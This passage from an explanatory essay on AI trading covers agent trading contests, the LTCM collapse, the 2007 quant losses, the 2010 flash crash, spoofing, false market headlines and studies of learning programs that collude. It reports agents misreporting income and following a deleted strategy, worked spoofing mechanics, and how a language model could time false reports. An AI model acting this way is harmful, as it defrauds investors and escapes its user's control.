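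The agents' funds were still $34.3 million ahead on paper, mostly in tokens that would be hard to sell at the recorded price. People who bought early and sold to later buyers made far more than any agent did by trading. An AI system trying to acquire money might therefore do better by persuading people that it can trade than by trading. Similarly, Truth Terminal became rich through its posts, without any trading skill.

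### How often people beat the market

Most professional fund managers fail to beat the market too, as ThinkAdvisor notes. This is largely because index fund investors earn the market's return before costs, so all other investors together must earn the same before costs and less after them. Traders do worse as a group in perpetual futures, where every gain is another trader's loss. Together they lose whatever they pay in fees, and frequent traders pay more.

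*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared models with professional investors. The models traded US shares with simulated money for seven weeks from 19 November 2025. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%. Over the same period, an S&P 500 fund gained 4.3%, and funds linked to the investors Bill Miller and Cathie Wood gained about 10% and 8%.

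Jiang and colleagues credit the two investors with independent reasoning that the models lacked. But DeepSeek beat both investors, and the two are a poor stand-in for human traders. Miller is famous for beating the S&P 500 for 15 years in a row, which hardly any fund manager has done. Seven weeks is also too short to judge the skill of either a person or a model.

### A missing world model or an ordinary competitor?

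Language models have so far done badly against opponents who adapt, as sceptics such as LeCun would expect. But failing to beat an index fund is weak evidence that an agent lacks a world model. Most people also fail to beat the market, and they have the kind of world model that LeCun thinks LLMs lack. Even a trader who understands markets very well could earn nothing extra from information that everyone else has.

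Limited access to information may explain part of the agents' results. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that agents in public contests lack private research and get worse prices than professionals, and that the same agents should do better inside a good hedge fund. The models do seem to know the basics of trading. In *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)*, the trading firm Optiver reports that language models given the exam its interns take could price simple scenarios and outline basic strategies.

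Mistakes that have nothing to do with competition are better evidence for the sceptics. An agent can reduce its leverage when prices swing more widely, or stop making trades whose fees exceed the likely gain, without outwitting anyone. Some of the agents that Barton and colleagues studied also recorded income that the simulation never paid, and one was still following a strategy three weeks after its user had deleted it. Losing track of its own accounts and instructions is a more basic failure for an agent than misjudging other traders.

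People also overtrade and take reckless risks, and developers can correct several such faults in AI agents with a few lines of ordinary code. An agent with limits on its trading might lose money more slowly, and might match an index fund if it mostly held one. To earn more than the fund, it would still need knowledge or speed that its rivals lacked.

Public contests may also miss the first agents with a lasting edge. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, said that no trading bot he follows has shown one. He expects the owners of a successful bot to keep quiet, since they could make more money by trading than by attracting attention.

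## Why did mathematically sophisticated funds collapse?

A trader can forecast prices well and still go broke. This has happened to several hedge funds (private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people) run by leading economists and mathematicians. These funds had most of what AI agents lack in public contests, including private research, low trading costs and careful models of risk.

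### Long-Term Capital Management

The most famous case is Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), which began trading in 1994 under John Meriwether, a celebrated bond trader. His partners included Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options. Investors earned 42.8% after fees in 1995 and 40.8% in 1996, according to *Arbitrage*, a chapter of MacKenzie's 2006 book on financial models.

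LTCM specialised in *convergence trades*, bets that two prices that should match will move closer together. For example, Royal Dutch and Shell were separately listed companies that split the income of one oil business in a fixed ratio. In 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than that ratio implied. A trader could buy $100 of Shell shares and sell short $108 of Royal Dutch shares with a claim on the same income. If the premium vanished while Shell's price stayed the same, the trader would make $8. A fall in the oil price would hurt both shares about equally, so it would hardly affect the trade.

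Most of the gaps were much smaller than 8%, and LTCM borrowed heavily to make trading on them worthwhile. In one trade on the gap between two interest rates, it made $35 million on a position of $5 billion, a gain of 0.7%. But it had put up only $100 million to $125 million of its own money, so it earned 28% to 35% on that money in eight months or less.

The official account of the fund's near-collapse is the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). At the end of August 1998, LTCM held over $125 billion in assets. It had started the year with $4.8 billion in capital, which implies leverage of more than 25 to 1. A fund with $25 of assets for every $1 of capital loses that whole $1 when its assets fall by 4%. But LTCM's capital had shrunk to $2.3 billion by the end of August, so its leverage was about 54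 to 1, and a further 1.8% fall in its assets would have wiped out the remaining capital.

A general fall in bond prices would have done LTCM little harm, because its short sales would have gained about as much as its purchases lost. The danger was that the assets it owned would fall relative to the ones it had sold short, in many trades at once. The partners knew this, so although the correlations between their positions had typically been 0.1 or less, they ran their analyses with correlations of around 0.3 for safety. Their model put the fund's volatility at 14.5% a year, compared with an actual figure of 11%.

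### From the Russian default to the rescue

MacKenzie thinks LTCM's success helped destroy it. Banks and other hedge funds saw its profits and looked for the same trades. Their buying helped LTCM at first, because it closed the price gaps faster. But by 1998, many firms held parts of what MacKenzie calls a "superportfolio" of overlapping positions. On 7 July the bank Salomon Brothers announced that it was closing its US arbitrage desk, which held many of these positions. Salomon sold them quickly, and everyone else who held them lost money.

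On 17 August Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on its rouble debt. LTCM lost little in Russia itself, but frightened investors everywhere moved into the safest assets and those that were easiest to sell. LTCM had usually sold such assets short and bought riskier or less traded ones, betting that the price gaps between them would narrow. The gaps widened instead. Other traders with the same positions also lost money, and some sold because their managers or clients were nervous or because their risk limits required it. Their sales widened the gaps further. LTCM's partners had expected wide gaps to attract buyers, but most of the likely buyers were selling.

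LTCM lost 44% of its capital in August. The rise in correlations between its positions, to about 0.7, explains only part of the loss. If its 13 major positions had been equally large and equally volatile, a rise in correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 would have increased the fund's volatility by 43%, to about 6% a month, and a 44% loss would still have been more than seven standard deviations. The individual gaps must therefore also have moved much further than the model allowed.

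LTCM then faced something like a bank run. On 2 September Meriwether told investors about the loss, and his letter was on the internet within minutes. Assets that people believed LTCM owned immediately fell in price. Bonds whose value depended on hurricane damage dropped 20% that day, although hurricanes had become no more likely. This was an example of reflexivity, since the belief that LTCM would fail made failure more likely. Banks that had bought options from LTCM could demand collateral based on the options' current price. Hardly anyone was trading these options, so the banks could choose from a wide range of plausible prices, and they chose ones that hurt LTCM. This cost the fund about $1 billion, nearly half of its September losses.

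On 23 September, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put $3.6 billion into LTCM in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks, but the money was private. The firms were protecting themselves, because LTCM had estimated that its 17 largest trading partners could lose $3 billion to $5 billion if it defaulted. The original investors and partners kept about $400 million.

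Many of LTCM's forecasts were sound. The Royal Dutch premium rose above 17% during the crisis and disappeared in the spring of 2001. The trader in the example above would have been down $9 when the premium reached 17%, before making the expected $8 by 2001. A trader with only $5 of capital would have run out of money before the premium disappeared.

### Leverage or imitation?

The Working Group mainly emphasized leverage. It also found that LTCM had spread its money across many markets but not many strategies, because nearly all its trades depended on gaps narrowing. MacKenzie replies that leverage explains why LTCM was vulnerable, but not why prices moved so far. In early 1998 its leverage was about 27 to 1, the same as the average for the five largest investment banks at the end of that year. The comparison makes LTCM look somewhat safer than it was, since banks have other sources of cash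 and income.

MacKenzie's best evidence comes from *swap spreads*, the gap between the interest rate on certain contracts between banks and the rate on government bonds. A rush to safety should widen this gap in every country. If traders were also abandoning copies of LTCM's positions, the gap should widen most in the countries where LTCM had bet that it would narrow.

| Country | LTCM's bet on the gap | Change by September 1998, in basis points |
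| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Narrower | +40 |
| United States | Narrower | +23 |
| Japan | Neutral overall | +7 |
| France | Wider | +6 |

This pattern fits MacKenzie's explanation, and he also points to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which set off another rush to safety. Meriwether's next fund, JWM Partners, held similar but much smaller positions and roughly broke even that month. Other firms also had far less money in such trades by then. But JWM used less leverage than LTCM, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations. The price data also came from JWM, and several of MacKenzie's interviewees were former LTCM partners, who had reason to prefer an explanation other than recklessness.

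### Three days in August 2007

In August 2007, several funds that chose shares by statistical rules suddenly lost money. Newspapers reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost 5% to 30% so far that month. Most of these funds balanced their purchases with short sales, so a fall in the market should have had little effect on them.

The funds keep their positions secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The amount invested in share i is

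ωᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ) / N,

where Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day, Rₘ is the average return and N is the number of shares. If the average was zero, a share that fell 4% gets a purchase twice as large as one that fell 2%. The strategy profits when prices bounce back.

Its profits had been shrinking for years. Before trading costs, it earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006. To match the 1998 return in 2006, a fund would have needed leverage of about 8 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, counting purchases and short sales together. Khandani and Lo think many managers responded to falling profits by borrowing more. The table shows the simulation's results, and the last column, added here, follows $100 through the four days.

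| Date | Return at 2 to 1 | Return at 8 to 1 | $100 at 8 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95.36 |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | $84.56 |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | $74.89 |
| 10 August | 5.92% | 23.67% | $92.62 |

A fund that kept its positions would have recovered most of its losses on the fourth day. A fund that halved its positions on the evening of 9 August, as a prudent manager or a worried lender might have insisted, would have ended with about $84.

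No news explains these returns, and the main indexes of shares, bonds, currencies and commodities did not move unusually on 7 and 8 August. Khandani and Lo infer that a large fund or a bank's trading desk sold a portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on US mortgages. It had to sell the shares it owned and buy back the ones it had sold short, which moved prices against every fund whose model had picked similar shares. Those funds then cut their own positions, which caused more losses. When the selling stopped, prices recovered.

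They stress that their evidence is indirect. They could not tell whether there was one initial seller or several, or whether the first sales were forced or voluntary. In a second paper with the same main title, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, they identified two waves of selling, on the mornings of 1 and 6 August, and found that traders who normally smooth out price movements began withdrawing on 8 August.

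Khandani and Lo also describe a deliberately silly strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and sells short those with even ones. If several large funds used it and one quickly closed its positions, the others would lose money. They could infer from the loss that other people were using the strategy, but not whether it normally works.

### Chinese funds in 2024 and the losses of 2026

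Chinese quantitative funds went through something similar in February 2024. Many held shares in small companies, which had done well the year before. Fortune (2024) reported that a slump in those shares triggered losses in popular derivatives known as "snowballs", and that brokers dumped stock-index futures. State-backed funds then bought large companies' shares to steady the market. *How China's equities intervention caused a quant fund quake* describes this as disastrous for funds with leveraged market-neutral trades. A fund that owned small companies and had bet against the main indexes could lose on both sides.

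Many of the funds' products lost more than 15% in a week, Qatar Tribune reported. Ziang Fang, a portfolio manager at Man Group, compared the episode with August 2007 and blamed crowded positions and high leverage, according to the South China Morning Post. But funds that applied rules to large companies mostly avoided these losses. Advisor Perspectives (2024) describes a model portfolio of bets for and against large Chinese shares that gained about 11% in the first two months of the year. The collapse therefore came from many leveraged funds choosing the same small companies, rather than from rule-based trading in general.

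Hedge funds' losses in October 2026 were milder. 金融界's *高盛：全球对冲基金遭遇疫情以来最广泛回撤* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs data for 22 October, when human stock pickers lost 1.4%, computer-driven funds 1.3% and multi-strategy funds 1.9%. It was the first day since the Covid pandemic that all three groups fell by more than 1%. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* reports that an index of market-neutral funds lost 2.48% over the month, compared with 0.87% for the S&P 500.

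The common factor was shares in AI companies, which many funds owned and sold together. Nothing suggests that AI traders caused the fall. The fall was also far from a collapse, since stock pickers were still up 14.3% for the year in mid-October, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). But funds with different methods are now falling together more often. All three groups of funds lost more than 0.8% on the same day three times in 2026 by mid-October, which had not happened once between the pandemic and the end of 2025.

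### What the models left out

In 1998 and 2007, funds' forecasts of where prices would end up were often right, but their risk models were wrong. The models estimated volatility and correlation from years when fewer investors held the same positions. Once many did, one investor's selling caused losses for the others, a pattern absent from the past data. With less borrowing, the funds would only have had some bad weeks, but their heavy borrowing forced them to sell before prices recovered.

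LTCM's partners knew that other traders were copying them, which is one reason they assumed higher correlations than they had observed. But they had no measure of how much money was in the same trades or how much of it was borrowed. Funds hide this from one another, so an AI system could read every account of 1998 and 2007 and still not know how crowded its own positions were. It could look for indirect signs, such as unrelated strategies starting to rise and fall together. Agents built on the same language model may also crowd into a trade without copying anyone, as the memecoin agents did.

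Knowing about the danger may not be enough to avoid it either. Khandani and Lo point out that if all managers agreed to borrow less, each could attract clients by breaking the agreement and reporting higher returns.

### Funds that kept winning

The strongest counterexample is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician James Simons. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) puts the fund's average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after. Medallion looks for statistical patterns in prices, often without a theory of why they exist. Its record is good evidence that an informational model can be enough to beat other traders for decades.

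Luck is a poor explanation for Medallion's record. The best of 10,000 worthless strategies should show a Sharpe ratio of about 0.7 over 31 years, according to a formula from Bailey and colleagues. Medallion's yearly returns before fees imply a ratio of about 2.

Renaissance pays out Medallion's profits to keep the fund at around $10 billion, which is small for such a successful fund, and closed it to outsiders long ago. Outside clients can invest in the firm's larger funds, which hold shares for longer and have done much worse. In 2020 Medallion gained 76%, while the main fund for outsiders lost about a fifth. Renaissance evidently could not extend Medallion's results to much larger sums, even with much the same staff and data. Medallion was also vulnerable to crowding. Zuckerman recounts that it lost heavily in August 2007, and that Simons overrode its computers and cut its positions.

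High-Flyer, the Chinese fund manager whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, also started the AI company DeepSeek, has had a more uneven record. It trades with machine-learning models and managed more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in 2021, but at the end of that year it apologised to its clients for heavy losses. In 2025 its funds returned about 57% on average, Bloomberg reported, though part of that return came from a strong rise in Chinese shares. DeepSeek's chatbots are separate from the fund's trading models, so their mixed results in public contests don't show how well High-Flyer trades.

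Survivorship makes both the winners and the losers hard to interpret. Khandani and Lo describe a gamble with a 98% chance of winning $100,000 and a 2% chance of losing $1 million. If 100 funds each took it once a year, about 82 would have a perfect record after ten years, and their clients might mistake luck for skill. People also write books and hold official inquiries about a collapse like LTCM's, but not about a fund that uses similar mathematics to earn a modest return for 20 years. Databases don't solve the problem, because hedge funds choose whether to report to them. The database that Khandani and Lo used lacked many of the best-known funds in the news in August 2007.

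## What do flash crashes show about moving prices without understanding them?

In the *flash crash* on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% in four and a half minutes and recovered within about a quarter of an hour. The damage from the crowded selling of August 2007 had built up over days. No news explained the 2010 fall or recovery. Regulators traced the fall to one large order from a fund manager that only wanted to reduce its risk.

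### From 2:32 to 3:08

The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), written jointly by staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500. The holder of one contract gains or loses $50 for every point the index moves, and a contract was then worth about $55,000. The E-mini's price usually moves a few milliseconds before share prices do, so disruption in the E-mini market spreads quickly to shares.

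Shares had been falling all day. At 2:32 pm in New York, the fund manager Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. Its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If volume doubled, the program would sell twice as many contracts, even if the price had dropped. It finished in about 20 minutes. According to the regulators, the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using methods that took account of price and time.

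High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute and hold positions only briefly, bought many of the contracts at first but soon tried to sell them, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading added to the total volume, and the Waddell & Reed program sold faster when volume rose.

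By 2:45:28, buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), the executive chairman of the exchange company CME, told the US Senate that just before then, several traders' sales of 1,100 contracts had pushed the price down 12.75 points in about half a second. Roughly $60 million of selling therefore moved the main US share index future by more than 1%.

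CME's computers then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could place and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Some individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes because so few buyers were left. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

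### Where the buyers went

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade to see who bought and who sold. They identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and about 190 as slower market makers. Both groups buy and sell all day and keep their positions small. Together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what Waddell & Reed was selling.

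The high-frequency traders' purchases and sales had the same relationship to price changes during the crash as on the three days before. These traders normally got rid of contracts quickly, and shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 as the price fell further. The market makers did change their behaviour, but they kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause. A program can therefore make a crash worse by trading as it does every day.

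CME objected to the regulators' emphasis on one sale, noting that the 75,000 contracts sold were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale (quoted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010). But volume is a poor measure of how much selling a market can absorb when traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. The sale was the largest change in any trader's E-mini position that year, and it needed buyers who would keep the contracts.

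### How fake orders move a price

*Spoofing* means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. Suppose a trading program has posted the only orders for a share, offering to sell 600 at $10.02 and to buy 600 at $10.00. If the shares for sale outnumber the shares sought by more than three to one, the program lowers both prices by four cents. This rule is sensible when orders are genuine, because a large excess of sell orders often precedes a fall in price.

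| Step | Shares offered | Shares wanted | Program's bid | Program's offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 600 | 600 | $10.00 | $10.02 |
| A spoofer offers 4,000 shares at $10.05 | 4,600 | 600 | $9.96 | $9.98 |
| The spoofer buys 300 at $9.98 and cancels the fake order | 300 | 600 | $10.00 | $10.02 |

The spoofer sells the 300 shares back to the program at $10.00, makes $6, and can start again. The spoofer doesn't need an opinion about what the share is worth, but does need to know how the program reads the order book. The fake order must also stay far enough from the current price that nobody accepts it. If a large buyer suddenly paid $10.05, the spoofer would have sold 4,000 shares in a rising market.

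Navinder Sarao, who traded the E-mini from London, automated this with a modified version of ordinary trading software. When the CFTC (2015) charged him, it said his program placed four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices and moved them with the market to keep them at least three or four price levels above the best offer. On the day of the flash crash, the program ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). Only 81 contracts traded. The fake orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book.

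### Did Sarao cause the crash?

US authorities blamed Sarao for part of the crash because the excess of sell orders over buy orders was one of the conditions that led to it. He admitted this when he settled the case, but a defendant's admission is weak evidence of what caused the crash. He also cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall.

In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested how much such orders move the price. Using data from 34 trading days, they measured how changes in the order book affected the price over the next five seconds. Adding 2,400 contracts to the sell side, at the distance Sarao typically used, lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points. The fall before the pause was about 500 basis points, or 37,000 times as large. A second method, which followed the effect for about two minutes,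 also gave a tiny estimate. They think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and find the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data.

Their estimate is an average over mostly ordinary days, so it may not apply to an afternoon when buyers were already leaving. Sarao's orders also stayed in the order book for hours rather than seconds. Aldrich and colleagues concede they can't rule out that programs tracking orders deep in the book detected the imbalance and stopped trading.

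Sarao kept placing fake orders for years, which also suggests that they had some useful effect. The CFTC says he made over $40 million from trading the E-mini between 2010 and 2015, and the court ordered him to give up $12.9 million of gains and pay a $25.7 million penalty. He also used other kinds of fake orders and chose when to place them. A trader can earn a lot from price changes of a fraction of a percent if he causes them often enough and knows their direction in advance.

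### False text

Sarao's orders misled programs that read the order book, and false news can mislead both programs and people. At 1:07 pm on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell about 143 points, or 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). S&P 500 companies lost $136.5 billion in value, according to a Reuters figure cited by KQED. Oil prices and government bond yields also dropped. The news agency announced at 1:12 that the message was false (Associated Press, 2013), and prices quickly recovered.

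A false headline on 7 April 2025 had a much larger effect, because investors were desperate for the news it contained. Share prices had been falling since President Trump announced broad tariffs five days earlier. That morning a television host asked Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, about a 90-day pause, and Hassett replied only that the president would decide. Within two hours, a headline was circulating that Trump was considering a pause. Prices swung by 8% in about 30 minutes, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025). Shares briefly gained $2.4 trillion in value, according to Jones' *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause' triggered a wild stock market jump* (2025).

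Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied amid false*, headlines, reconstructed how the claim spread:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:09 | Share prices start to rise |
| 10:11 | An account on X with about 700 followers posts the claim |
| 10:13 | An account with 850,000 followers repeats it |
| About 10:14 | Presenters on the business channel CNBC mention it while explaining the rally |
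| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House calls it fake news |

Reuters also ran the story, citing CNBC, and later withdrew it. The owner of the larger X account told the *Wall Street Journal* that the market's movement had helped make the headline seem credible. The rise in prices became evidence for the headline that was supposed to explain it, which is a small example of the reflexivity Soros describes. Nobody has established who wrote the headline, and it may have started as an honest misreading of the interview.

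A language model could have written either message, but so could anyone. The first had an effect because it carried a trusted name, and the second because of its timing. Both did more damage than the best-known case that did involve AI. In May 2023, an apparently AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and the S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3%. It recovered within minutes, after local firefighters said there had been no explosion.

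### Knight Capital

Moving prices can also be ruinous. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, installed new software but left an old program on one of its eight servers. The new software used a signal that also activated the old program. When customers' orders arrived, the old program began sending orders to the market and did not stop when it had bought or sold enough.

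According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Closing the positions cost Knight more than $460 million, or about 7% of their value, and it needed a rescue from other investors within days.

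Knight's program had no model of the market, yet it moved more prices than most manipulators do. It lost money for the same reason as the buyer of 300 shares in the first order-book example, and that money went to the traders on the other side of its trades.

### A position beforehand and a way out

Even a manipulator who holds a position that gains from the false price has to close it before prices recover. The 2013 hackers could have sold short $1 million of an index fund at 1:06, using $100,000 of their own money. They would have gained about $9,700 if they had bought it back at the lowest price a few minutes later, but probably nothing if they had waited until 1:30. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group whose known motives were political, claimed the attack (Common Dreams, 2013).

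Exiting the trade was even harder in April 2025. Someone who recognised the headline as false and sold short at the peak would have had a good profit by 10:40. But on 9 April Trump announced a real 90-day pause, and prices rose above the peak of the false rally, so the same trader would have lost money by holding the position for two days.

James Craig, a Scottish trader, found it difficult to profit from moving prices. In 2015 the SEC charged him with setting up Twitter accounts that imitated well-known investment researchers and posting false claims of fraud at two companies. One company's shares fell 28% before the exchange halted trading in them, and the other's fell 16%. Craig traded both companies' shares around the time of his posts but made less than $100.

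Part of this task suits a language model. The writer of a false report knows in advance when it will appear and that it is untrue, whereas forecasters struggle because their rivals read the same news. The writer must also guess whether prices will rise or fall, which GPT-4 did well when it rated headlines. Guessing how far prices will move, and how soon somebody will deny the story, takes knowledge of other traders' fears and of how fast newsrooms check a claim. Craig evidently lacked that knowledge. Sarao needed less of it, because he could watch the order book respond and cancel his orders within moments. A trading algorithm might also learn spoofing by trial and error, because the feedback is so quick.

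### Pauses, cancelled trades and surveillance

Exchanges use *circuit breakers*, rules that stop trading when prices move too far or too fast. CME still pauses trading in individual contracts. Topstep, a company that works with futures traders, says these pauses typically last 2 to 10 seconds and the exchange cancels the orders that triggered them. For individual US shares, a price that stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds triggers a five-minute pause. All US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. The fall on 6 May 2010 would have triggered the current 7% rule, but the rules at the time required a larger fall.

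A pause gives people time to notice that nothing has happened and to place new orders, but the five-second pause in 2010 may not fully explain the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that the normal link between futures and share prices did not return for almost ten minutes after the pause. They also found that public reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund arrived later and later during the crash. The recovery began just after the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports were first marked as late. They could not tell whether the delays had frightened traders or were only a side effect of heavy trading.

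Circuit breakers are less useful against false text. Market-wide halts apply only when prices fall, so they could not have stopped the April 2025 rally. A five-minute pause would have ended long before the White House denied the story.

Exchanges can cancel trades afterwards, as they did on 6 May 2010 for more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Someone who bought Accenture for a cent did not keep the shares. Cancellation limits what a manipulator can gain from the most extreme prices, but it also discourages honest buyers. If a trader buys at a very low price and sells after the recovery, the exchange may cancel only the purchase, leaving the trader with an unwanted short position. After Knight's error, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, and the firm bore nearly all of its losses.

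Surveillance is slower still. Exchanges and brokers record who placed each order, so investigators can look for accounts that took a position just before a false report or cancelled almost all their orders. CME had contacted Sarao about his orders as early as 2009, Treasury & Risk (2015) reported, and on the day of the flash crash it reminded him that traders must place orders in good faith. He went on spoofing until April 2015, when British police arrested him at the request of the US and a judge froze his assets. He spent four months in jail and later helped prosecutors with other cases. A judge then sentenced him to a year of home detention, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported.

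## Can trading algorithms learn to manipulate or collude?

Navinder Sarao devised his scheme of placing fake orders himself and used a program to carry it out. A program might find such a scheme on its own through reinforcement learning, in which it tries different actions and records what each one earns in each situation. Over many rounds, it learns to favor the actions that have earned the most.

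Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, let programs of this kind trade in a simulated market. The programs learned to hold back from competing with each other, and earned more as a result, even though they could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate.

### What two informed traders gain by holding back

In each round of the simulation, traders buy and sell a new asset that pays out at the end of the round. Two speculators know the payout in advance. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Information-insensitive investors ignore news and buy whenever the price is below the asset's average payout. A market maker sees only the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, and sets a price that keeps its own holdings small and stays reasonably close to the likely payout.

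The speculators' own orders move the price against them. Suppose the asset pays $100 on average but will pay $112 this round, and every share the speculators buy raises the price by one cent.

| Speculators' behaviour | Shares bought | Price | Profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both compete | 400 and 400 | $108.00 | $1,600 and $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 300 and 300 | $106.00 | $1,800 and $1,800 |
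| Only one holds back | 450 and 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

When both compete, neither can gain by changing its order alone. A cartel would choose 300 shares each, but then each member could earn more by buying 450. Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far the average profit π rises from the competitive level π_N towards the cartel level π_M:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N).

In the example, a profit of $1,750 each would give a Δ of 0.75. When there was little noise trading, the programs reached about that Δ and earned about 10% more than the competitive profit. With a thousand times as much noise, each program still earned about 54 units per round. The model's formulas give a competitive profit of about 49 units in both cases, so the excess was again about 10%.

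In this market, two traders colluding perfectly would earn only 12.5% more than two competing traders. Nearly all of the programs' profit came from knowing the payout in advance, an advantage that no language model had in the public trading contests. Collusion of this kind slightly raises profits, but only for traders who already have an advantage.

### Learning to punish a rival

The programs use *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with a score for every combination of situation and order size. After each round, it updates one score:

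new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation).

The forgetting rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and ρ sets how much future profits count. The situation consists of the last price, the last payout and the current payout. A program usually picks the order with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random. The random picks become less frequent over time.

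When noise was low and there were many information-insensitive investors, the programs learned a *price-trigger strategy*. Both traded cautiously if the last price had moved only moderately given that round's payout, and aggressively if it had moved a lot. Trading aggressively cut both programs' profits.

Dou and colleagues tested this by forcing one trained program to place a larger order for a single round. That program gained and its rival lost. In the next round both traded aggressively and did worse than usual, and a weaker punishment followed one round later. The programs ignored very small price disturbances but reacted about equally to medium and large ones, as they would if a threshold triggered the punishment. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, Δ fell to zero.

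Neither program modeled its rival. Early in training, when orders were mostly random, large orders earned the most and got high scores. Once both programs were placing large orders, those orders earned less and their scores dropped. Placing a large order after a moderate price also led both programs to trade aggressively in the next round, so the score for that choice kept falling until a cautious order scored higher. After a big price movement, a large order still scored highest, so each program chose it, which looks like punishment.

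### Learning to be too cautious

Price-trigger strategies fail when noise is high, because a big price movement no longer shows that a rival has traded aggressively. They also fail when there are few information-insensitive investors, because the market maker then tries harder to infer the payout from orders. Speculators have to trade cautiously to hide what they know, so noise dominates the price. Dou and colleagues prove that even perfectly rational speculators could not sustain this kind of collusion in either case.

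The programs made excess profits anyway, because of a bias in how they learned. A program that places a large order just as noise traders push the price against it takes a heavy loss, gives that order a low score and stops using it, so it never finds out that the loss was bad luck. If luck instead gives an order too high a score, the program keeps using it and corrects the score. Bad luck of this kind affects large orders most, so both programs end up trading too cautiously, much as a cartel would.

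When the researchers forced one of these programs to trade aggressively for a round, it profited at its rival's expense and the rival did not respond. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger strategy "artificial intelligence". Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that in both cases the programs stop acting aggressively and "in the long run, it's good for them". The effect was weakest at intermediate levels of noise.

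The two kinds of collusion also had different victims. With little noise, the information-insensitive investors lost about 108 units per round, which was the programs' entire profit. With high noise, the information-insensitive investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. Small investors who bet on price reversals are a real-world example of information-insensitive investors.

Collusion through a shared bias looks fragile. A program with a lower α forgets more slowly, learns more accurately and can take profits from a rival with a higher α. Dou and colleagues reply that nearly all the profit would disappear if every program lowered its α, and they found that programs allowed to choose their own α may settle on a high one. But a newcomer with no share of those profits would have little reason to keep its α high.

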